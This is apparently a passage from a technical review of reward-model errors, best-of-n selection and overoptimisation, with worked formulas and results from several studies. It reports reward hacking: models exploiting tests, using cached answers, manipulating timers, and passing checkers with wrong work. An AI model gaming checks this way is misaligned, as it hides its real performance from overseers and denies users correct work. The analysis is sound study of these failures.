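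The same paper describes the harm from reward errors as growing exponentially as β falls, because the formula for the loss contains exp(X/β). But when errors are independent of true value, this factor averages out and the formula gives zero loss at a fixed β. The exponential harm therefore requires errors that depend on true value. Mroueh also shows that the optimal policy's gain in true value is at most its gain in proxy score minus a correction for overrated outputs. For independent Gaussian errors, this correction equals half the actual gap between the two gains. This result also requires an optimal policy to exist, so it does not settle the heavy-tailed case.

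Experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues give more direct evidence of what training finds. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model to answer harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n came close to the best possible score at every KL divergence. PPO and GRPO, two widely used reinforcement learning algorithms, achieved only a fraction of best-of-n's gain in score, even after an extensive search for good settings.

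Algorithms that use this much more KL divergence than necessary seem unlikely to find policies that gain an enormous score with a tiny divergence. This is limited reassurance, because a policy can also exploit large errors at a high KL divergence, as the optimal policy at β = 1 does in the example with errors up to 1,000,000.

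## How does best-of-n selection behave when errors are not Gaussian?

Drawing more candidates never lowers the winner's average true value when errors are independent and Gaussian. With other errors, that average can peak and then fall as the number of candidates, n, grows. Whether and where it peaks depends on the true value of the candidates ranked at the very top.

### How fast the largest error grows

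The largest of n errors is usually close to the level that an error exceeds with probability 1/n. For a standard Gaussian, the probability of exceeding x shrinks roughly like exp(−x²/2), which equals 1/n when x is √(2 ln n). For an exponential with mean 1, the probability is exp(−x), which equals 1/n when x is ln n. For a power law with tail index a, it shrinks roughly like x^(−a), which equals 1/n when x is n^(1/a).

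The following are the average largest errors when each distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

| Candidates | Gaussian | Exponential | Power law, index 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 8.8 | 32 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 13.4 | 155 |

If true values are Gaussian, the largest Gaussian error and the best true value grow at the same rate as n increases. The largest power-law error grows much faster than the best true value, so the selected candidate is soon usually the one with the largest error.

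### Best-of-n uses only the ranking

The KL divergence of best-of-n doesn't depend on the shape of the error. Let u be the quantile of an answer's score, so that an answer with u = 0.99 outscores 99% of the answers the model would write. For a random answer, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the winner, it has density n × u^(n−1), and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

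KL = log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n,

because log u averages −1/n for the winner. At n = 1,000 this is 5.9 nats.

For the power-law error with index 3 from the discussion of KL penalties, before any rescaling, best-of-1,000 raises the average error by 12 points at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats. One of the policies in that discussion raised it by 15 points at 0.15 nats, but only by making some outputs ten million times more frequent, which best-of-1,000 can't do.

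Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the scores. Taking the logarithm of every score turns a power-law tail into an exponential one but leaves every winner the same. The outcome therefore depends on how true value changes with rank, and a heavy-tailed score is not a problem in itself.

Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers at quantile u. Gui and colleagues start from the identity

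winner's average true value = ∫ Q(u) × n u^(n−1) du,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. As n grows, the weight moves towards the top of the ranking. At n = 64, about 47% of winners come from the top 1% of answers, so a flaw confined to that 1% can decide the outcome while hardly affecting a reward model's overall accuracy.

Going from n to n + 1 candidates changes the selected candidate's average true value by ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u). The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the first n candidates all rank below u and the new one ranks above it. The new candidate changes the selection only if it outranks all the others. The factor is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding a candidate depends most on how Q changes near that quantile. For the 101st candidate, the effect depends mainly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile.

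Gui and colleagues use this formula to prove that the curve of true value against n cannot have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, adding candidates never lowers the true value on average. This condition holds for every independent error with a log-concave density.

### One large error in a hundred

In the earlier example with rare large errors, the true values and 99% of the errors have a standard deviation of 1, and the other 1% of errors have a standard deviation of 10. The best n in that example is about 50.

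| Candidates | Pool contains a large error | Winner has a large error | Winner's true value | Winner's true value if all errors were ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4% | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 50 | 39% | 17% | 1.34 | 1.59 |
| 100 | 63% | 30% | 1.27 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 96% | 0.24 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 0.25 | 2.72 |

("Large" here means drawn from the wider distribution. About half of these errors are negative, and some of the rest are too small to win, which is why the third column is lower than the second.)

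The winner's true value falls to a minimum of about 0.2 at n somewhat above 1,000 and then rises, but it doesn't return to 1.34 until n exceeds 10⁴². So in practice the best n is finite. If the rare errors had a power-law tail instead, the true value would not recover.

Tests with small pools would miss the problem, because at n = 10 the large errors reduce true value by only 0.04. Gui and colleagues give a general limit for bounded true values. If two reward models differ only in the top fraction δ of the ranking, their best-of-n results differ by at most n × δ times the range of true values. A flaw in the top 0.1% therefore has little effect until n approaches 1,000, and a test on a pool of 256 answers is weak evidence of what happens at n = 10,000.

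If all the errors are heavy-tailed, the best n can be small. Gui and colleagues calculate the best n for answers that are equally likely to be right or wrong. The errors follow Student's t distribution, which is bell-shaped with power-law tails. The best n is 5 for a tail index of 1, 11 for an index of 3, and 22 to 24 for an index of 5, whether the error's scale equals the gap between right and wrong or is three times as large.

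When scores are more accurate, the true value of the selected sample starts to fall at a larger n. In simulations with evenly spread true values and an index of 2.5, the peak moved from n = 12 when the correlation between score and true value was 0.5 to n = 32 when it was 0.95. With an index of 30, true value must eventually return to its average, but it was still rising at n = 512.

### How many turning points?

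*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) calls the turning point the *hacking threshold*. It defines the threshold as the largest setting of a selection method beyond which true value is lower, even though the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. If true value keeps falling after its peak, the literal definition doesn't identify the peak, because every later setting also qualifies. The paper's method and graphs use the peak as the threshold.

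Their main theorem states that true value has at most one turning point as n grows, provided only that it is bounded. This is too strong. Suppose a reward model ranks answers so that the bottom half are wrong, those between the 50th and 90th percentiles are right, those between the 90th and 99th are wrong, and the top 1% are right. The winner is then right with probability

0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

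This is 41% at n = 1 and 63% at n = 3. It falls to 29% at n = 25, returns to 63% at n = 100, and approaches 100% as n grows further. Someone who tested only up to n = 25 would conclude that n = 3 was best.

The proof uses a theorem that limits how often an average can change sign as n varies, but applies it to a function that itself changes with n. The result by Gui and colleagues adds the missing condition that Q must have a single peak. Under that condition, the curve in n also has at most one peak, so one can safely stop at the first n where another candidate no longer helps.

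Khalaf and colleagues also give conditions for a rise followed by a fall: Q must slope upwards at the lowest scores and downwards at the highest. The downward slope at the top matters at large n, but whether true value rises or falls at small n depends on the whole curve. Suppose Q rises from 0 to 1 over the bottom 5% of answers and then falls steadily back to 0. This curve meets both conditions, but a random answer has an average true value of 0.5 and the higher-scoring of two averages only 0.35, so selection does harm from the start.

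### When correct and incorrect answers have different tails

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study problems whose answers are simply right or wrong. Best-of-n then returns a correct answer exactly when the highest score among the correct answers beats the highest score among the incorrect ones. The step from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many candidates, the upper tails of the two groups decide. For Gaussian scores there are four cases:

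| Higher average score | Larger spread of scores | Accuracy as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% |
| Correct answers | Incorrect answers | Rises, then falls towards 0 |
| Incorrect answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% |
| Incorrect answers | Incorrect answers | Falls towards 0 |

If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher average wins in the long run. Yano and colleagues call the second row reward hacking. They estimate where the turn comes by setting the typical largest scores of the two groups equal, which gives

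n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of scores, c stands for correct and w for wrong.

Suppose half of all answers are correct. Correct answers have scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while incorrect answers have scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Accuracy is 50% at n = 1, peaks at 73% at n = 5, and falls to 43% at n = 100 and 9% at n = 1,000. The formula puts the peak at n = 7.4, close to the true peak, but this estimate is extremely sensitive to the standard deviations. If the standard deviation for incorrect answers is 1.5 instead of 2, the estimate rises to about 3,000.

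Accuracy falls towards zero in this example, even though everything is Gaussian, because the size of the error depends on whether the answer is correct. Gui and colleagues prove the same result for a bounded range of true values. If the errors are Gaussian and are widest at one true value, the winner's true value approaches that value as n grows, even if it is the worst in the range. In one of their simulations, the score ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but the winner's true value still fell by about 0.6 standard deviations between n = 32 and n = 512.

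#### Why a heavy-tailed score can be safe

Best-of-n can also benefit when correct and incorrect answers have different score tails. Suppose the scores of correct answers have a power-law tail with index 2 and those of incorrect answers have one with index 3, both starting at 1. At a score x, the density for correct answers is 2x/3 times the density for incorrect ones. A score of 30 therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 20, and a score of 300 multiplies them by 200. Although the overall distribution of scores is heavy-tailed, the accuracy of best-of-n approaches 100% as n grows. If the two indices were swapped, it would approach zero.

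This doesn't contradict Kwa and colleagues' theorems about heavy-tailed errors, which require the error to be independent of true value. If the error is independent, both groups have the same tail, but one is shifted, so under a power law accuracy returns to that of a random answer.

Yano and colleagues call such intermediate limits the *critical phase*, but expect it to be very rare because Gaussian scores reach it only if the two groups have identical distributions. That reasoning doesn't extend to other tails. Any independent power-law error leads to the critical phase, as does any independent exponential error, which produces a plateau.

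#### How quickly accuracy improves

Even when accuracy approaches 100%, an imperfect score slows it down greatly. If a tenth of answers are correct, someone who could always recognise a correct answer would fail at n = 100 only about once in 38,000 attempts, because the failure rate is 0.9ⁿ. For Gaussian scores where the correct answers have the larger spread, Yano and colleagues find that the failure rate shrinks roughly like a power of n. If r is the ratio of the two standard deviations, the exponent is −(r² − 1), ignoring factors that change more slowly. (The formula in their main text has −2(r − 1) instead, which comes from an approximation that their appendix does without.)

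When r is 1.2, this power of n falls by a factor of only 2.8 for each tenfold increase in candidates. If the spreads are equal, as with an independent Gaussian error, the failure rate shrinks more slowly than any power of n. In the power-law example with indices 2 and 3, the failure rate eventually shrinks like 1/√n, so using 100 times as many candidates reduces it to about a tenth.

#### What real scores look like

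Yano and colleagues tested the theory on 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each pair. The problems came from two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH), one formal-proof benchmark (MiniF2F), and one programming benchmark (CodeContests). Six open reward models scored the answers. Correct answers had the higher average score in each of 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, and incorrect answers had the larger variance in 16 of them. When the researchers analyzed problems individually, 71% of cases met both Gaussian conditions for reward hacking.

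Average accuracy nevertheless kept rising as n grew. With an eight-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, it rose from 33.5% at n = 32 to 39.5% at n = 8,192, and it also rose with the three other models that have full published results. One likely reason is that variance is a poor guide to the upper tail. On GSM8K, the scores of incorrect answers were skewed to the left for all six reward models, so much of their larger variance came from answers with very low scores, which best-of-n doesn't select.

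### Choosing n from data

#### Tail calibration

Gui and colleagues propose measuring the *tail excess*, which is the average true value of the highest-ranked answers minus that of all answers. If it is negative, the answers that best-of-n favours are worse on average than random ones. Estimating it requires answers with known correctness but doesn't depend on the reward model's scale.

They applied the check to public data with 32 answers per prompt from four language models released in 2024. The data cover five tasks and 13 reward models, or 65 combinations. For each combination, they compared the accuracy of the top four answers with that of all 32. The top four were less accurate in six combinations, all of them on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs. Accuracy clearly rose and then fell in only one of the six, the one with Eurus-RM-7B, where it peaked at n = 2 and dropped 5.9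 percentage points by n = 32. In three others, selection clearly lowered accuracy as soon as n exceeded 1, and the largest loss was 17 points by n = 32.

The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus had a tail excess of +13 points on programs from Llama 3 8B and −13 on programs from Claude 3 Haiku. A value of n that is safe for one pairing of language model and reward model may therefore be unsafe for another.

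To test whether the check could help set a limit on n, they split the prompts in half. Where one half had a negative excess, they chose the best n on that half and tested it on the other. On the six problem combinations, this raised accuracy by 9.2 points over best-of-32. A softer rule, which picked randomly from all 32 answers but favoured higher-ranked ones, did equally well.

The tail excess predicted well where a limit would help. Its AUC was 0.98, meaning that a case where the limit helped had a 98% chance of getting a worse reading than one where it didn't. Ordinary ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.97, a difference too small to distinguish with these data. The spread of the highest scores, which can be measured without knowledge of correctness, did worse than guessing, at 0.36. Limits helped in only nine of the 130 halves, so all these figures are based on few cases.

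#### Hedging

Khalaf and colleagues also begin with a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. Their method, *HedgeTune*, converts the proxy scores to quantiles and solves

∫ Q(u) × (1 + n ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0,

which finds the n at which the winner's average true value stops changing. The same idea tunes *soft best-of-n*, which draws n candidates and picks one with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). Setting λ to zero gives a random candidate, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n.

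They add a variant called *best-of-Poisson*, which makes the number of candidates random so that its average can vary smoothly. When proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is within 0.007 nats of that of exponential tilting with the same average score. They conclude that it approximates RLHF without retraining. This conclusion holds for RLHF on quantiles, which are bounded, but not for RLHF on raw scores with a heavy tail, where the optimal policy may not exist.

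One experiment used 60,000 answers to a single summarisation prompt, with the true score made to fall as the proxy score rose within the top 5%. From about n = 50, tuned soft best-of-n achieved roughly 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. A more realistic experiment used small reward models trained on the judgements of a larger "gold" model, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Where the gold score rose and then fell as n increased, the tuned methods stayed at the peak.

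#### Stopping without labels

Yano and colleagues try to estimate the turning point from the scores alone. After at least 32 answers, their rule fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores and treats the component with the higher mean as the correct answers. Sampling stops if the other component has the larger spread and the estimated n* is no more than the number of answers so far.

On the four reward models with full results, the rule reduced sampling by 21% to 32% at n = 8,192. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points for three of them and rose by 0.7 points for the fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI. On the problems where that model's accuracy fell with more sampling, accuracy ended at 11.6% with the rule and 5.7% without it. It had been 19.0% at n = 32, so the rule usually stopped too late or not at all.

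## What do the errors of real reward signals look like?

The reward models that researchers have examined mostly appear to give light-tailed scores on ordinary outputs. This is only partly reassuring, because developers can rarely observe the error separately from the score. Tests and answer checkers cannot give extreme scores, but they also make errors, and every wrong answer they pass gets the same top score as a correct one.

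### What the scores reveal about the error

A developer can compute the score U for any number of outputs but can seldom observe the true value V, and so can seldom observe the error X. Kwa and colleagues measured the tail of U instead. They consider a light-tailed U strong evidence that X is also light-tailed, though they note that X and V could both be heavy-tailed even when U is light-tailed, which they think is unusual.

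A short argument shows what the exception requires. Since X = U − V, an error above 2t requires either a score above t or a true value below −t. Therefore

P(X > 2t) ≤ P(U > t) + P(V < −t).

If the score U has a light upper tail and the true value V has a light lower tail, the error X = U − V must have a light upper tail, even if X depends on V. So when U has a light upper tail, X can have a heavy one only if some rare outputs are disastrous but get ordinary scores. Suppose an answer that scores 2 leads someone to wipe a company's database, which gives it a true value of −1,000,000 on the same scale. The error is 1,000,002, but it can't be detected from the distribution of scores. This cannot happen with a maths exercise, because the worst possible answer is only wrong.

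The extreme tail is also hard to sample. If a developer samples 16,000 outputs and finds none that are wildly overrated, they can be 95% confident only that such outputs occur less often than about once in 5,300. The low-KL policies discussed earlier exploit errors far rarer than that.

The sample also usually comes from the model before training. Liu and colleagues note that the optimised policy's outputs may be repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated. The errors on such outputs may look quite different from those in the sample.

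### The Hill estimator and the quantile plot

The *Hill estimator* measures how heavy a power-law tail is. If the tail index is a, and we divide the values above a high threshold by that threshold, the logarithms of the results follow an exponential distribution with mean 1/a. The estimator is the average of these logarithms:

1. Sort the scores and choose a number k of the highest ones.
2. Use the next score down as the threshold.
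3. Divide each of the k scores by the threshold and take the natural logarithm.
4. Average the k logarithms to estimate 1/a.

Suppose the five highest of 100 scores are 40, 20, 15, 12 and 10, and k is 4. Dividing the top four by 10 gives 4, 2, 1.5 and 1.2, whose logarithms are 1.39, 0.69, 0.41 and 0.18. The average of these logarithms is 0.67, and the estimated tail index is its reciprocal, 1.5. The standard error of the average is roughly the average divided by √k, or 0.33, so a real analysis needs far more than four scores.

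Analysts repeat the calculation for many values of k and check whether the estimate settles. For a power law with index 5, it stays near 0.20. For a light-tailed distribution, it drifts slowly towards zero as k shrinks. With an exponential distribution, for example, it averages 0.32 for the top 10% of scores, 0.18 for the top 1% and 0.13 for the top 0.1%. A single estimate of 0.20 could therefore come from either a power law or an exponential.

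The Hill estimator is also hard to apply to reward models because they learn from comparisons, which leaves the zero point of their scores arbitrary. Adding 100 to the five scores above lowers the Hill estimate from 0.67 to 0.10, which raises the estimated tail index from 1.5 to 10. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) applies a version of the estimator to scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, where a "heavy tail" means many answers score close to the maximum.

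A *quantile plot* does not depend on the zero point. It pairs each score with the value that a reference distribution exceeds equally often. If the points form a straight line, the scores have the same shape as the reference distribution, apart from their location and scale. By a common convention, the i-th highest of n scores gets the probability (i − ½)/n. An exponential variable with mean 1 exceeds ln(1/p) with probability p, so the five scores give these points:

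| Score | Probability | Exponential value | Slope from the previous point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 3.10 | |
| 12 | 3.5% | 3.35 | 8 |
| 15 | 2.5% | 3.69 | 9 |
| 20 | 1.5% | 4.20 | 10 |
| 40 | 0.5% | 5.30 | 18 |

The increasing slope suggests a tail heavier than an exponential. For a truly heavy tail, the slope would keep growing without limit. Most of the increase here comes from a single score, which is a common problem with such plots.

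### Measurements from 2024

Kwa and colleagues used both methods on two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. (One sentence in the paper names Llama 7B-chat as the second scorer, but the plots and results name Starling.) They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat.

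| Reward model | Texts | Shape of the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | Random tokens | Roughly Gaussian |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Random tokens | Heavier-tailed than a Gaussian; Hill estimate about 0.20 |
| Starling 7B-alpha | Written by Llama 7B-chat | Roughly Gaussian, skewed left; Hill estimate does not settle |

The middle result is ambiguous. An outlying point on the exponential quantile plot could indicate a heavy tail. A Hill estimate of 0.20 would mean a tail index of 5, but an exponential distribution gives almost the same estimate from the top 1% of its values. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the texts written by Llama, because a language model is a more realistic starting point for training than random tokens.

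They also searched for high-scoring texts, because random samples seldom reach the extremes. The search used Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a fast version of a method for finding text that defeats a chatbot's safeguards. The best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own outputs, but Llama had only about an exp(−1340) probability of writing it.

If a policy writes this text a fraction α of the time and otherwise behaves like Llama, its KL divergence from Llama is approximately

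α × ln(α/q),

where q is the text's original probability. With α at 1%, the divergence is 13.35 nats and the average score rises by only 0.026. With the same 13.35 nats, a threshold could keep only the best one in 630,000 of Llama's outputs. Under a KL penalty, writing the text 1% of the time would pay off only if β were below about 0.002.

The search looked for high scores without regard to probability, so it could have missed texts that score lower but are far more likely. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out a tail heavy enough to cause catastrophic Goodhart in some situations.

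Another experiment deliberately gave a reward a heavy-tailed error by adding a term based on how often the word "the" appeared. It then trained a language model with PPO while adjusting the KL penalty towards a target. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text with more uses of "the" than usual. Later it wrote "the" over and over, and the proxy score passed one billion.

This experiment shows that training can find and exploit a heavy-tailed error despite a KL penalty. The error was unusually easy for training to find because the model could gradually increase its use of "the", and anyone who read the outputs would have noticed the overuse. Kwa and colleagues add that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the rewards would have prevented it.

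### Newer measurements on right and wrong answers

Problems with checkable answers show the error more directly. All wrong answers to a problem have the same true value, so any difference between their scores must be error. Gui and colleagues suggest plotting the logarithm of the fraction of wrong answers that score above each level. A straight line indicates an exponential tail, a line that bends downwards indicates a lighter tail, and a line that flattens out indicates a heavier tail.

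Yano and colleagues tested six reward models from the top of RewardBench 2, a 2025 benchmark. The models' errors are large. Across the 18 combinations of reward model and dataset, the mean score of right answers exceeded that of wrong answers by 0.5 to 1.4 standard deviations of the wrong answers' scores. Wrong answers had the higher mean score on 11% of individual problems.

The shape of the error also depends on which model wrote the answers. When the 8B Skywork model based on Qwen3 scored wrong answers to MATH problems, the scores had a skewness of −0.89 for answers by Llama 3 8B and +0.30 for answers by Pythia 12B. The scores of wrong answers were skewed to the right in six of the 18 combinations, and right skew is more harmful than left skew when selection is strict.

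For the answers that Pythia 12B wrote to MATH problems, Yano and colleagues also fitted several standard distributions to each problem's scores. These are the shares of problems on which four of the distributions passed a goodness-of-fit test, with a 1.7-billion-parameter Skywork model as the scorer:

| Distribution | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 45% | 23% |
| Skewed Gaussian | 65% | 43% |
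| Student's t | 44% | 27% |
| Laplace | 23% | 0% |

Allowing for skew improved the fit considerably, while allowing for power-law tails, as Student's t does, made little difference. This is evidence against heavy tails in the range the data cover, but that range is short. The published fit statistics imply that each fit used only about 300 wrong answers, so they provide almost no information about errors rarer than one in 300. Both models that wrote the answers are old and small by current standards, and a stronger model's wrong answers might get high rewards more often.

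Gui and colleagues showed that changing the input format can move errors to the top of the ranking. They sampled 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 500 MATH problems and scored them with a Tulu 3 reward model. When the reward model was given both the question and the answer, the top 1% of answers were correct 5.4 percentage points more often than average. When it was given only the answer, the top 1% were correct 3.1 points less often than average, and best-of-n accuracy peaked at n = 4 and fell by 6 points by n = 256.

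Missing information does not fully explain the failure. When Gui and colleagues hid the question but kept the usual chat format, the top 1% were again better than average, by 4.9 points. A Skywork reward model did not show this failure on any of these inputs. An error measurement made with one prompt format may therefore not hold for another, even for the same reward model.

### Tests and answer checkers

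Many training runs now use checkers, such as unit tests for programs, that score an output 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If the true value is also 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one, the error can only be −1, 0 or 1, so heavy tails are impossible. But a wrong output that passes still gets the same score as a correct one.

Let p be the share of attempts that are correct, s the share of correct attempts that pass, and f the share of wrong attempts that pass. The share of passes that are truly correct is then

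p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f).

If the checker passes 95% of correct attempts and 5% of wrong ones, it gives these results:

| Attempts that are correct | Passes that are correct |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

A pass from the same checker is therefore reliable on easy problems but not on very hard ones. If only ten of 1,000 programs are correct, the tests pass nine or ten of them but also about 50 of the 990 wrong ones, so most of the programs that pass are wrong.

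Drawing attempts until one passes does not make a passing attempt more likely to be correct, because the first to pass is as likely to be correct as any other that passes. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, a single attempt has a 0.95% chance of being correct and passing. Allowing more attempts raises the chance of ending up with a correct answer, but never above 16%.

Exponential tilting has the same ceiling. It multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so as β approaches zero, the policy comes to produce only passing outputs, 16% of which are correct. Reaching that limit takes only 2.8 nats of KL divergence, and optimising harder has no further effect.

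Reducing false passes helps most. In the same example, cutting the false-pass rate from 5% to 0.5% would raise the share of passes that are correct from 16% to 66%, while passing every correct attempt would raise it only to 17%.

A reward model used as a pass-or-fail checker would have a much higher false-pass rate than 5%. We can roughly estimate the rate from the means and variances that Yano and colleagues report, if we treat the scores as Gaussian. A cut-off that passed 95% of correct answers would also pass between 30% and 79% of wrong ones, depending on the reward model and dataset. If 10% of all answers were correct, between 12% and 26% of the answers that passed would be correct.

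#### False passes can increase during training

The calculation treats f as fixed, but f is an average over the wrong outputs a model produces. Some wrong outputs may pass every time, such as a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Training rewards these outputs as much as correct ones, and if they are easier to learn, f can rise.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in the evaluation of language models, cites suggestive evidence of such a change. On a benchmark of reward hacking in tool use, DeepSeek-V3 exploited flaws in 0.6% of cases, compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero, a version of the same model trained further with reinforcement learning. The survey does not generalize from this result beyond the one model family.

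These exploit rates count attempts to game the task and leave out honest mistakes that the checker misses, so they are not false-pass rates. They can still be large enough to matter. If every exploit passed and another 10% of attempts succeeded honestly, 94% of passes would be honest at the lower exploit rate and 42% at the higher one.

The false-pass rate also depends on what counts as correct. Wang and colleagues note that a checker that tests only the final answer gives the same score to careful reasoning and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning. The lucky guess is a false pass if the user wants a proof, but not if they want only the answer. AI judges can assess the reasoning too, but Wang and colleagues warn that these judges have their own blind spots and linguistic biases, which the policy can learn to exploit.

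### Wrong answers that pass and correct answers that fail

A few false passes can matter a lot when they occur among the highest scores. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that the model completes half the time. In its June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

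The pass-or-fail calculation suggests why the range is so wide. On short tasks, a model usually succeeds honestly, so a little cheating barely changes the results. On the longest tasks, which determine whether the estimated horizon is 10 hours or 200, honest success is rare and cheating can account for most of the passes.

*EvalSafetyGap* lists earlier cases from METR in which models exploited visible tests, used cached answers or manipulated the timer that measured their performance. It recommends that reports of such cases state whether the model could see the tests or scoring code, how the evaluators decided what counted as an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole.

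OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found errors in the opposite direction. This benchmark consists of 500 real software problems, and tests decide whether a model has solved them. In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these (82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that rejected correct solutions. The Decoder, a technology news site, described the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

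A false rejection harms selection less than a false pass, because it discards a correct attempt without putting a wrong one in its place. It still makes a model look worse than it is, and in training it withholds reward from correct work.

The audit does not show that false rejections are more common than false passes. OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, where false rejections would be found. False passes would be among the problems that models appeared to solve.

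The two kinds of error can also occur together. If a test accepts only one way of solving a problem, most honest solutions fail, but a model that remembers the published solution passes. The same audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so a pass on such a problem may reflect memory more than skill.

### Will future rewards have heavier tails?

Kwa and colleagues argue that future reward signals could have heavy-tailed errors, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world. Their example is a stock-trading agent rewarded with its profits, since financial returns are known to be heavy-tailed.

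The example is good evidence about the reward but not necessarily about the error. If the agent's owner wants only profit, a huge profit has a huge true value, so there is no error. Error arises when profit is a proxy for something else, such as skill. Someone who chooses among a thousand trading agents by last month's returns wants the one that will do well next month. Profit from luck is then an error, and if luck has a much heavier tail than skill, the agent with the highest returns is probably just the luckiest.

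More generally, a score above 2t requires either an error above t or a true value above t, so

P(X > t) ≥ P(U > 2t) − P(V > t).

If a score is heavy-tailed and the true value has a light upper tail, the error must be heavy-tailed. Online engagement may fit this description, since a few posts attract enormous audiences but are plausibly not proportionally more valuable. Measuring audience size cannot settle whether they are, because that is a judgement about value.

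For long, open-ended tasks, the distribution of a grader's overall error depends on how the errors on separate steps combine. If they are independent and add up, the total tends towards a Gaussian. If they multiply, as when a forecast compounds a growth rate over many periods, the result tends towards a heavy-tailed log-normal distribution. Suppose each step has an independent error with standard deviation 0.3. After 100 steps, the top 1% of totals are at least 7 above average if the errors add. If the errors instead apply to the logarithm of the estimate, the top 1% of estimates are at least 1,000 times the median.

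METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show that errors on long tasks can be very large, but one case is not enough to determine the shape of a tail. Scores on the individual tasks were also bounded, and the wide range of estimates came from converting those scores into hours. In the experiments by Kwa and colleagues, the only clearly heavy-tailed error was one they had added. The case for heavier tails in future rewards is therefore still mostly an analogy with other fields.

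Capping the reward would remove the heavy tail but can create a new error. As Kwa and colleagues point out, a trading agent with capped rewards has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account. If the cap on losses is $1 million, losing $1 million and losing $1 billion reduce the agent's reward by the same amount.

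## Why does true reward fall in experiments if the errors look light-tailed?

Light-tailed errors that are independent of true value should not make true reward fall under strong optimisation, and the reward models that researchers have examined mostly give light-tailed scores. Yet in the best-known experiment on reward models, true reward rose and then fell as optimisation got stronger. The most likely explanation is that the errors depended on true value, so that the answers with the highest scores were worse than answers that scored a little lower.

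### The 2022 experiment

Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters, because human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed. They generated pairs of answers, marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and collected 100,000 of these comparisons, keeping a tenth for testing. With the rest they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. (They left out two smaller ones, which did little better than chance.)

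The answers came from GPT-3 models, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters. The researchers optimised against each proxy by best-of-n, with n up to 60,000 (10 nats of KL divergence), and by reinforcement learning with PPO, usually without a KL penalty. They scaled the gold scores so that the starting model's scores had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores:

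best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the coefficient of a KL penalty. The researchers found both formulas by trying various forms, not by deriving them. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives its peak. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). It returns to the starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, with a gold score of β × d. It returns to the starting level at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at its peak.

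For example, using invented values, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, true reward under best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, or about 150 candidates, and the whole gain is gone by about 24 million candidates. If α is 1 and β is 0.4, true reward under reinforcement learning peaks at 20 nats, and the whole gain is gone by 148 nats.

#### Model size, data and the KL penalty

Larger proxies could be optimised further before true reward fell. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, and β shrank as the proxies grew. A small change in β moves the peak in true reward a long way. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106.

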